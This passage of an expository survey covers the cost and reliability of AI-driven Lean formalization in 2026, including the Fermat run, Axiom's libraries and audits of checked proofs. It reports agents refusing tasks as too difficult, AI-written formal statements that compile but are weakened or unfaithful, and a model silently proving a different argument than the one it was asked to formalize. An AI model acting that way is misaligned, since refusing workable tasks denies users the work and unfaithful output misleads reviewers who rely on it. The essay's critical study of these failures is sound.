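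Someone who pays to have a paper formalized might learn of errors in it. While formalizing the paper on covers, Theo found that one of its lemmas was false as stated and produced a counterexample that Lean verified. The main theorem may still be true, but its published proof has a gap. Theo added the affected bound as an axiom and proved the rest.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAPER2LEAN*, formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization, totaling 411 pages. Because the papers share much of their background, the team first had an AI system formalize part of a textbook and combined the result with existing code in a common library. The final collection has 110,910 lines. Building it took 2.2 billion tokens, not counting the tidying of finished proofs. The paper gives no dollar cost. Experts later judged 473 of the 494 formalized items faithful and corrected the others.

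The lowest costs are for single theorems. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to formalize a theorem together with its proof. Each attempt cost $0.32, and with up to four attempts the system produced a complete proof of a correctly translated statement for 36.7% of the test problems. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used AIPROVER as a helper, each attempt cost $1.55 and the success rate was 79.8%. If every problem got all four attempts, a success would cost about $3.50 with AIPROVER alone and $7.80 with Claude Code. However, AIPROVER alone leaves nearly two thirds of the problems unsolved, and solving those would cost more.

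### Three kinds of price

| Project | Source | Lines | Time | Main model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Topology textbook, 241 pages | 130,000 | 2 weeks | ChatGPT 5.2 | About $100 by subscription |
| Bryant and colleagues | The same textbook | 85,472 | 24 days | ChatGPT 5.2, then Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude's part only: about $160 by subscription, $8,895 at list prices |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Combinatorics textbook, over 500 pages | 130,000 | 1 week | Claude Opus 4.5 | About $100,000 at list prices |
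| Rammal and colleagues | 26 textbooks and lecture notes | 483,918 | About a week each | Claude Opus 4.6 | 183 billion tokens, weighted by price |
| *Beyond the Library* | Main theorems of 7 papers | 20,544 for two of them | 6 months | Claude Opus 4.8 | About $1,200 by subscription, $13,681 at list prices |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 papers, 411 pages | 110,910 | – | GPT-5.6-Terra | 2.2 billion tokens, unweighted |
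| Milikić and colleagues | 2 short papers, plus benchmarks | – | Within a month | GPT-5.5 | $200 by subscription |
| Jana and colleagues | Single theorems with proofs | – | – | Leanstral-1.5, with more training | $0.32 per attempt |

The last column mixes subscription fees, list prices and token counts, which are not comparable. A subscription is a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. List prices apply to customers who pay per token, as a company running thousands of agents at once normally has to.

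In the Claude part of the Isabelle project (second row), the agent wrote 2.66 million tokens and read 17.2 billion from the cache. The team used about $160 worth of a $200 subscription. At list prices, the same work would have cost $8,895, about 56 times as much.

Nobody outside the companies knows which price is closer to the cost of the computing. A provider may sell subscriptions at a loss to win customers, or it may make a large profit on list prices. Urban considered both explanations, and also that the companies may want the data. If subscriptions run at a loss, part of the saving is a subsidy the provider could withdraw.

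Ignoring the difference leads to bad comparisons. Urban's $100 and the $100,000 for Grinberg's textbook bought the same number of lines, so the second project looks a thousand times as expensive. But Urban also ran a program that priced the agent's use at list rates. The program recorded $658 of use in one stretch of about 50 hours, or $13 an hour. Two weeks of continuous work at that rate would cost about $4,400, which lowers the ratio from 1,000 to about 23. Some of the remaining gap reflects differences in the books and in how complete the formalizations are.

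A raw token total can make a project look much more expensive than it was, because most of the tokens in an agent's log are repeated reads from the cache. Models also differ in their price per token and in how many tokens they need. Bai and colleagues gave two models the same 81 items to prove, and both proved all of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6-Terra, so it would save money only if its average price per token were less than about 29% of GPT-5.6-Terra's.

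### Cheaper models for part of the work

A project can also save money by mixing models. AutoformBot used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mainly to read documents, and Claude Opus 4.6 for most other work. This is Babbage's principle again, since the user pays for the stronger model only where the work requires it. A user could also have a cheap model write proofs and an expensive one repair those that fail.

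A short calculation shows when this saves money. Suppose a cheap attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, and the expensive model charges b to fix a failure. The average cost is a + (1 − p)b. Using the expensive model from the start costs b, so the cheap attempt is worthwhile if

p > a/b

If the cheap model costs $1 and the expensive one $10, trying the cheap model first breaks even when it succeeds one time in ten. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the average cost is $5. This assumes that repairing a bad draft costs as much as starting again. The saving would be larger if the draft had the right outline, and could be smaller if it was built on a bad definition.

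The method is riskier for definitions and theorem statements than for proofs, because a cheap model's mistake there may still compile, and nobody would know to send it for repair. Each of the models that Bai and colleagues compared wrote 80 of 81 statements correctly, but the statements came from only three papers in one field.

### Missing prerequisites

The price of formalizing a statement varies enormously, even within one field. The best and worst results in ATLAS for three fields illustrate this.

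| Field | Textbook or notes | Statements formalized | Weighted tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Real analysis | 98.9% | 3 million |
| Analysis | Projection theory | 65.8% | 37 million |
| Combinatorics | Algebraic combinatorics | 94.9% | 39 million |
| Combinatorics | Boolean functions | 40.7% | 53 million |
| Algebra | Introductory algebra | 85.8% | 13 million |
| Algebra | Representations of Lie groups | 40.0% | 613 million |

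At $5 per million tokens, each success cost about $17 in real analysis and about $3,100 in the notes on Lie groups. Mathlib already covers real analysis thoroughly, so many of those statements needed little new work. Rammal and colleagues found that the hardest statements often relied on material that Mathlib lacked and the book didn't explain in detail. Workers often refused to build so much material, calling the task too difficult, although some tasks became possible after the planner split them into smaller ones.

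More advanced books also have harder proofs, so the table can't separate the two causes. *Beyond the Library* also identifies the limited scope of formal libraries as a major bottleneck in formalizing research. If missing prerequisites are the main cause, the price of formalizing a paper should fall sharply once somebody has paid to formalize the definitions it shares with other papers.

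## August to November 2026: the largest formalizations and the dispute over formalizing everything

Fermat's Last Theorem depends on much number theory that Mathlib lacked, so formalizing it tested whether agents could supply missing prerequisites on a large scale. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic used Claude agents to formalize the theorem in 11 days. Axiom, an AI mathematics company, released a much longer formal proof in October and a 16-million-line library in November. By then mathematicians were arguing about whether to formalize all of mathematics this way.

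### The Fermat run

The proof starts from a supposed solution of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and uses it to construct an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation. By Wiles's argument, this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that a much simpler modular form must also exist, but there are no modular forms of that type, so the supposed solution can't exist.

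Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the agents followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The agents also had to formalize the older theorems it relies on. In the Xena post *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says the literature involved runs to thousands of pages. He adds that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but an earlier Lean project had already covered the smaller odd primes.

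The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. About 7% of the final code, excluding automatically generated boilerplate, comes from those attempts. The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, an open platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

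The platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. The platform divides a proof by letting an agent prove a theorem using other statements on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call the result a proof-sketch.

One of their examples is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. If someone picks more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has √n or more picked neighbours. On a square, for instance, any three corners include one with two picked neighbours, and √2 is about 1.4. Huang's proof uses a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each corner, and its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. It needs three main facts:

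- A suitable matrix, with 1 or −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, has √n as half of its eigenvalues and −√n as the other half.
- Deleting the corners that nobody picked removes fewer than half the rows and columns, and the largest eigenvalue of what remains is still at least √n.
- That eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of picked neighbours that any picked corner has.

The proof-sketch derives Huang's theorem from these facts and a small supporting lemma, and each of them becomes a separate task. Once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

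In Prove2Me, an agent needs only the statements of the results it uses. It doesn't have to compile their proofs, and a new proof of one result can't break another. AutoformBot's agents, by contrast, merged their changes into a shared project that the system had to keep recompiling. Prove2Me also stores a description of each statement in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing results. Agents can also submit disproofs. While formalizing Huang's theorem, one agent relied on a statement that another disproved, and the first agent then added a missing condition.

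DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, attributes the early failures on Fermat to the lack of a shared record like this one. But the agents also ran in a new software framework and could reuse code from the failed attempts, so The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* overstates the case when it calls the platform the only variable. Chen and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of better software from that of better models even in their own smaller projects.

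The successful run began in the early hours of 7 August, with dozens of agents working in parallel. People wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, though Peng occasionally suggested priorities. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August. The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems proved by then.

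The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Another step, which they had expected to take weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

Agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, to avoid wasting effort on false ones. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before any agent had started a proof.

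### Building and rechecking 13 million lines

A "proved" mark on Prove2Me is provisional because the platform checks each proof separately, against the statements it relies on. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform. A day later, it built them as a single Lean project, with the build configured to fail if the theorem depended on a `sorry` or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then confirmed the main statement, and nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepted every declaration. Buzzard also compiled the code and ran comparator on it.

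A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. According to Xena, that is nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes. Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that rechecking the proof with comparator takes another 15 hours, on one core but with up to 300 gigabytes of memory. If such a machine rents for $5 an hour, building and rechecking the proof costs about $104.

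Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counts 60,475 files in the code, with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. The files are probably this short because Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs separate. Two files for each theorem would account for 59,022 of them.

This separation made the work easy to divide but left a lot of duplication. Anthropic published an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run. By its count, roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another proof file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The code is far from meeting Mathlib's standards. It has no comments, and its versions of the major theorems cover only the cases needed to prove Fermat's theorem.

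### What the run cost

Anthropic puts the run at about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the next version, lists Fable 5.1's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same prices when Fable 5.1 came out. The output therefore cost

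6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000

That is about $10 per theorem, or 2.3 cents a line. The Next Web made the same calculation and called it an illustration, because a company pays less than its list prices for its own computing.

The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, whom Asher cites, estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about ten billion lines of Lean. At 2.3 cents a line, this would cost about $230 million. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the total would fall to about $185 million.

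These totals leave out the text the agents read, which may have cost more than the text they wrote. In the project to formalize Grinberg's textbook, output accounted for about $14,000 of the estimated $100,000. If the Fermat agents read as much per token written, and caching saved them as much, the full cost was about seven times the output cost, or $2.1 million. At that rate of 16 cents a line, formalizing all of mathematics would cost about $1.6 billion. The multiple could be much higher, since output was less than 1% of the cost at list prices in the Isabelle topology project.

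The six billion tokens also appear to cover only the successful run, so the failed attempts would be an additional expense.

At the old rate of a week a page, 2,000 pages would take people 40 person-years, or $4 million at $100,000 a year. On these rough figures, the agents cost between a thirteenth and about half as much, with $2.1 million as the upper figure, and they finished in 11 days. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his five-year grant, which covers part of a different proof of the theorem.

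Machine checking adds almost nothing to the cost, but human reading could add a lot. If experts at $200 an hour could read 1,000 lines an hour, which would be very fast, ten billion lines would cost $2 billion to read, more than any of the estimates above for writing them. Prove2Me reduces the reading by requiring a person's approval only for the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and a list of intermediate milestones. As in Szegedy's plan, an agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, but here a person compares the result with the original.

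Maintenance costs money as well, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib can break old proofs. Moving the Fermat code from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required changes to 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, 5,672 of which needed individual repair. If a repair costs $1, a tenth of the cost of the average proof, an upgrade like this costs about $5,700. Each such upgrade would cost about $4.4 million for ten billion lines written in the same style.

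Formalizing smaller theorems no longer requires such large budgets. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues describe how six agents on two $200 subscriptions formalized material from a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are used to make decisions under uncertainty. The agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days.

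### Axiom's libraries and the Riemann hypothesis

The Fermat proof was the largest in Lean for less than two months.

| Formalization (2026) | Source | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Thousands of pages | 13 million | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million | 24 days |
| Stacks Project, November | About 7,500 pages | 16 million | – |
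| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | New proof | 17 million | – |
| Riemann hypothesis, 25 November | Shorter version | 76,000 | – |

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, a little like the primes among whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all: three infinite families and 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. One part of that proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem, took Gonthier's team six years to formalize. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that formalized the whole classification in 24 days.

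In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also report finding an issue in a published argument for one component of the classification, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved the theorem a different way, so the classification still stands.

The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started it in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the formal version as a library that other people can import into their own proofs. At the Fermat rate of 2.3 cents a line, the output would cost about $370,000 for the Stacks library and $1 million for the classification.

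Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then an open problem, and released it on 20 November (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that separate computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version from 25 November.

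The second version is less than a 220th as long as the first, so price per line seems a weak basis for a budget. At 2.3 cents a line, the first would cost $391,000 and the second $1,750, though the second may have depended on work done for the first. The number of lines per source page also varies between books, from about 260 for Grinberg's textbook to between 2,100 and 2,900 for Axiom's two projects. Lichtman's figure of ten billion lines could therefore be far too high or far too low.

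### What missing prerequisites add

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, a large body of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. Asher compares a formalization of about 33,000 lines, which assumed two results from class field theory, with one of 1.2 million lines, which assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms.

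If the two versions are otherwise similar, prerequisites account for about 97% of the longer one. At 2.3 cents a line, the shorter version, which assumes the two results, would cost about $760, and the longer one about $27,600. Importing the existing proofs could save about $27,000 on the next paper that needs the same results, but only if the code is general and well organized enough to reuse.

Reusable code, like Mathlib's, costs more to write. Suppose it costs k times as much as code for a single project, and u projects would otherwise each have to write their own. Leaving maintenance aside, the reusable version saves money when

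u > k

If k is 5, for example, the library starts to save money with the sixth project. If nobody uses it, the money spent on it is wasted unless the check itself was worth paying for. Much of the dispute over formalizing everything is about how large u and k are.

### The case for formalizing everything now

Asher, who built a search tool for Lean, thinks that u will be very large. He argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that they can build only on what is already formal. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena. The Fermat, unit distance and sphere-packing projects each built their own background mathematics in incompatible forms, and Asher wants that background to be formalized only once.

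Asher therefore supports Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, modelled on the Human Genome Project. It would coordinate universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments. He wants the resulting library to be public, with one definition of each concept and a link from each formal statement to its informal source. He accepts that the Fermat code doesn't meet this standard.

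He also wants new software for libraries of this size. At the speed of the Fermat build, a single machine would need about six months to compile ten billion lines, so the work would have to run on many machines that share results.

IFP, an American think tank, published a different plan for spending a similar sum, a $112.5 million contest among mathematics institutes to formalize all of mathematics within five years. Human experts would first translate statements by hand, and AI systems trained on those translations would do much of the rest. This would put people in charge of the definitions from the start, but the plan is based on the assumption that AI systems fail at long tasks, which the 2026 projects have made out of date.

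### The case against rushing

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026), all experienced in formalization, share the goal but object to pursuing it as fast as possible. They argue that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is valuable mainly if it helps them generalize the result, connect it to other subjects or find better definitions. Avigad and colleagues expect the 13 million lines to have little lasting value.

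Their best evidence comes from sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is the densest in eight dimensions, and a team of mathematicians was formalizing her proof in Lean. In February 2026 the AI company Math, Inc. produced its own formalization. The original team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away. They continued with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

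This case is telling because the team wanted exactly this theorem in Lean and still had no use for the finished code. But it is only one project, and newer models may write code that is easier to clean up. The case also supports Asher's demand for a well-organized library as much as it supports delay.

The claim that checking correctness adds little is more convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem than for mathematics as a whole. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof. He is less sure of the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that links number theory to other fields, and he looks forward to machines exposing incomplete arguments there. He notes that some papers rely on results that are merely "known to the experts". The problem that Axiom found in the classification is another example of what checking can reveal. Such checks can be worth paying for even if nobody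 imports the code.

Avigad and colleagues also warn that a bad library would be worse than none, because it could discourage good research and make a second attempt hard to fund. They offer little direct evidence for this. The QED project's failure didn't prevent Mathlib from succeeding two decades later, although QED had spent very little. A more concrete risk is that thousands of proofs will come to depend on a poor definition and will all need repair if it is replaced.

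Falling prices are another reason to wait. Fable's output price dropped by 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and a better model might also write shorter code. Waiting is sensible for anyone with no immediate use for the result, as it was for the factory owners who delayed buying electric motors. It makes less sense for class field theory, which people already need to check new work.

### Whether the Stacks library answers the critics

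Axiom released its Stacks library less than three weeks after Avigad and colleagues published their objections. The library avoids several faults of the Fermat code. Its source is a general reference work, so its theorems aren't limited to the cases that one proof needs. Human editors had already ordered the material, stated every assumption and given each result a permanent four-character tag. Axiom links every Lean declaration to one of these tags, so a reader can find the original text. Many proofs in algebraic geometry and number theory also rely on this material, so u could be high.

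So far, though, the evidence that the library is easy to reuse comes from Axiom. At 16 million lines, the library is more than six times the size of Mathlib, and users will have to compile it and keep it working as Lean changes. A fair test would be to formalize several new papers in algebraic geometry with and without the library and compare the total costs. If outside teams regularly import it, Avigad and colleagues' main objection will not apply to this library.

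Even then, the result might not carry over to other subjects. De Jong and his collaborators spent two decades organizing the Stacks Project before any agent translated it. Much of the remaining literature is scattered across papers with conflicting conventions, and somebody would have to choose common definitions before agents could turn it into a comparable library.

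## 2026: what a checked proof guarantees and what it does not

By autumn 2026, announcements of new theorems often came with the news that Lean had checked the proof. In a Xena post of 12 November, Buzzard explains how much weight to give such checks and suggests four questions to ask about any Lean project, particularly one that an AI system wrote. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the proof rely only on Lean's standard axioms? Does a second kernel accept it? Software can answer the last three, but answering the first requires understanding the mathematics.

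### Statements that compile but are wrong

Buzzard's first example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation, it is

```
∀ a b c n : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version also requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

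A sound kernel gives some protection against this kind of mistake because it rejects every proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. The weak statement is still true and often easier to prove, so no failure prompts anyone to look for the mistake. The stray hypothesis in the earlier example about odd primes weakened the statement in this way.

Any mathematician who knows Lean could find the missing condition in Buzzard's example, but some statements, like the draft of the Hodge conjecture, rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those 26 definitions carefully.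 Reading the 5,600 lines would cost $11,200, assuming a reader covers 100 lines an hour and is paid $200 an hour. That is about 1% of the roughly $1 million that the output would have cost at the Fermat rate.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If a mistake in a definition had removed a real simple group from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. This reasoning doesn't cover a definition that accidentally added extra groups to the list, because it would still be true that every finite simple group is on it.

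Among the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, Buzzard counts around 38 whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That is about one in eight of the manuscripts with code. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

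OpenAI also withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for formal proof, because more than half the release had no code, and three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark for research in theoretical computer science, reports that experts had to revise 31% of the AI systems' formal theorem statements but only 15% of their formal proofs. Lean rejects a faulty proof and shows the AI system what went wrong, but it gives no such message when a formal statement doesn't match the original theorem.

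### An audit of formalized textbooks

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, examined what can be wrong with code that compiles. They first had agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. The agents fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements and wrote another 12 with unfinished proofs. The researchers then compared the formal statements with the book, and did the same for two earlier projects, including the $100,000 formalization of Grinberg's textbook.

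A language model judged whether each Lean statement implies the textbook statement, and whether the textbook statement implies the Lean one. If both are true, the translation is faithful. If only the first is true, the Lean statement is stronger than the original, but it still passes the audit because a reader can derive the original from it. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook statement, it fails.

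The audit also translated the Lean statements back into English, as in Szegedy's plan, and used a model from a different company to compare the translations with the book.

To test the judge, two of the researchers regraded 20 statements from their own project, ten that it had passed and ten that it had failed. They agreed with all the passes and eight of the failures. In the other two cases, the judge had misunderstood Mathlib's conventions. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of passes and failures, the sample measures the judge's accuracy and gives no estimate of how common failures are. The confirmed failures included these:

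| In the textbook | In Lean |
|---|---|
| A definition of three related quantities | A definition of one of them |
| A theorem with no condition on the size of a matrix's entries | The same theorem with an added bound on the matrix |
| A theorem about n × n matrices for every n | Seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7 |

All of these compile. Meek and colleagues conclude that measuring success by compilation substantially overstates the quality of a formalization. Their evidence is weakest for M2F, the other earlier project. For 1,834 of its 1,864 statements, the only English text available was M2F's own description of the code, so the judge could test little more than whether the code matched that description.

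Lean users had already found serious faults in ATLAS, Meta's collection of 26 formalized textbooks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes their discussion. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta had reported 56% of the targets complete, and could not find a target without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results AutoformBot had proved seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. AutoformBot's model judges had passed this work. The complaints concern only parts of ATLAS, and the mathematicians who reviewed Stanley's notes were much more positive, so the quality probably varies a lot between books.

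### A true theorem with a different written proof

Even when the formal statement is faithful, an AI system that only has to produce a proof that passes Lean's checks may establish that the theorem is true without establishing that the paper's written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues point out that people use "autoformalization" for two different tasks. One is to prove a theorem in Lean from a faithful formal statement, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a whole text, including the arguments in its proofs, without changing the meaning.

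In one example, researchers wrote a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the written one would have been misled.

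Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow driven by an outside force can blow up, meaning that it breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper along with Lean code described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the paper and the code differ.

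One is a lemma about a function that the proof computes from another function. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves of different frequencies k. Taking m derivatives multiplies the size of a wave by up to about |k|^m, and computing the output can cost another factor of |k|. If m + 4 derivatives of the input are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m + 4). The terms to be added are therefore at most about

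|k|^(m + 1)/|k|^(m + 4) = 1/|k|³

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where these terms have a finite sum, so the paper's count works. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

The other detailed example is an estimate involving pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions are the same. The Lean version has a different bound, which includes an additional quantity, and a different proof.

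Both differences are in intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their finding matters mainly to people who want more than the final theorem. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative estimate for another problem can't cite this Lean code for it, and a referee still has to check the paper's argument, because Lean has checked a different one.

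A project could ask its agents to follow the paper more closely. The instructions in *Beyond the Library* require exactly the proof in the paper, but Lean cannot enforce that. A project could also translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the translation and compare it with the original argument. That is true for anyone who wants to verify the original paper. But someone who only wants a readable proof could replace the paper with the translation, and a mistake in the English would not put the theorem in doubt.

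The gap between formal and written proofs may become more common because researchers have started to publish the formal proof first. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean's new role as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing a proof that people can understand. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related equations, held back one result because its Lean verification wasn't finished.

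### Why no program can translate everything faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such number, r is meaningless, and the remark has no faithful translation.

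For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n. A careless translation can still compile, because Lean's function `sInf`, which gives the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. The code would therefore set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark.

A translator that is always faithful would have to determine whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every polynomial when k is 9 or more. Their proof uses the fact that for any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. Determining whether the equation has no solution for some n is therefore the same as determining whether the program runs forever on some input. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program stops on one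 given input.

Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty by the Solvability Complexity Index, the number of successive limits needed to reach the answer. The halting problem has index 1. A computer can run the program for t steps and answer "yes" if it has stopped and "no" otherwise. As t grows, the answer eventually settles on the right one, although nobody may know when it has. Deciding whether n exists has index 2. More complicated definitions, which alternate between "for every" and "there is", can raise the index to any finite value. A translator that handled all of them would have to solve problems of every finite index, which is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

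The theorem applies only to a translator that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists. As far as anyone knows, people can't meet that standard either. A translator that can ask for help avoids the problem. For example, Lean's `Nat.find` also picks the smallest number with a given property, but it requires a proof that such a number exists. An AI system could use it and ask the author for the missing proof. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator but doesn't show how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers, for which the audits are better evidence.

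### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Buzzard's second question, whether the code compiles, is easy to answer for a small project but was harder for Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. He first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-written code could in principle delete files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a larger machine.

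A Lean build can succeed without checking the main theorem's proof if the file containing that proof isn't part of the build. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends making sure that the file is included.

The result can also change with the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release, and eight theorems in the other files now depended on an axiom that the site hadn't listed. This was harmless, because the axiom is one of Lean's three standard ones. More seriously, thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

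Buzzard's third question is about the list of axioms. This list exposed the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September, because it showed an extra axiom from `native_decide`, a feature that lets a proof depend on the result of running compiled code. When a piece of text was requested from an impossibly distant position, the compiled code returned the whole text, but Lean's logical definition returned nothing. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and it can prove anything from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within hours and the remaining mismatch between the compiled code and the definition in five days.

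However, if an agent can't prove some fact, it can add the fact to the theorem as a hypothesis instead of declaring it as an axiom. The list won't show it, so only someone who reads the theorem's statement will notice.

### Bugs in the kernel

Finally, a false theorem could get through because of a flaw in Lean's logic or in the kernel, the program that applies it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives a reason to trust the logic. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would surprise most mathematicians far more than a bug in Lean.

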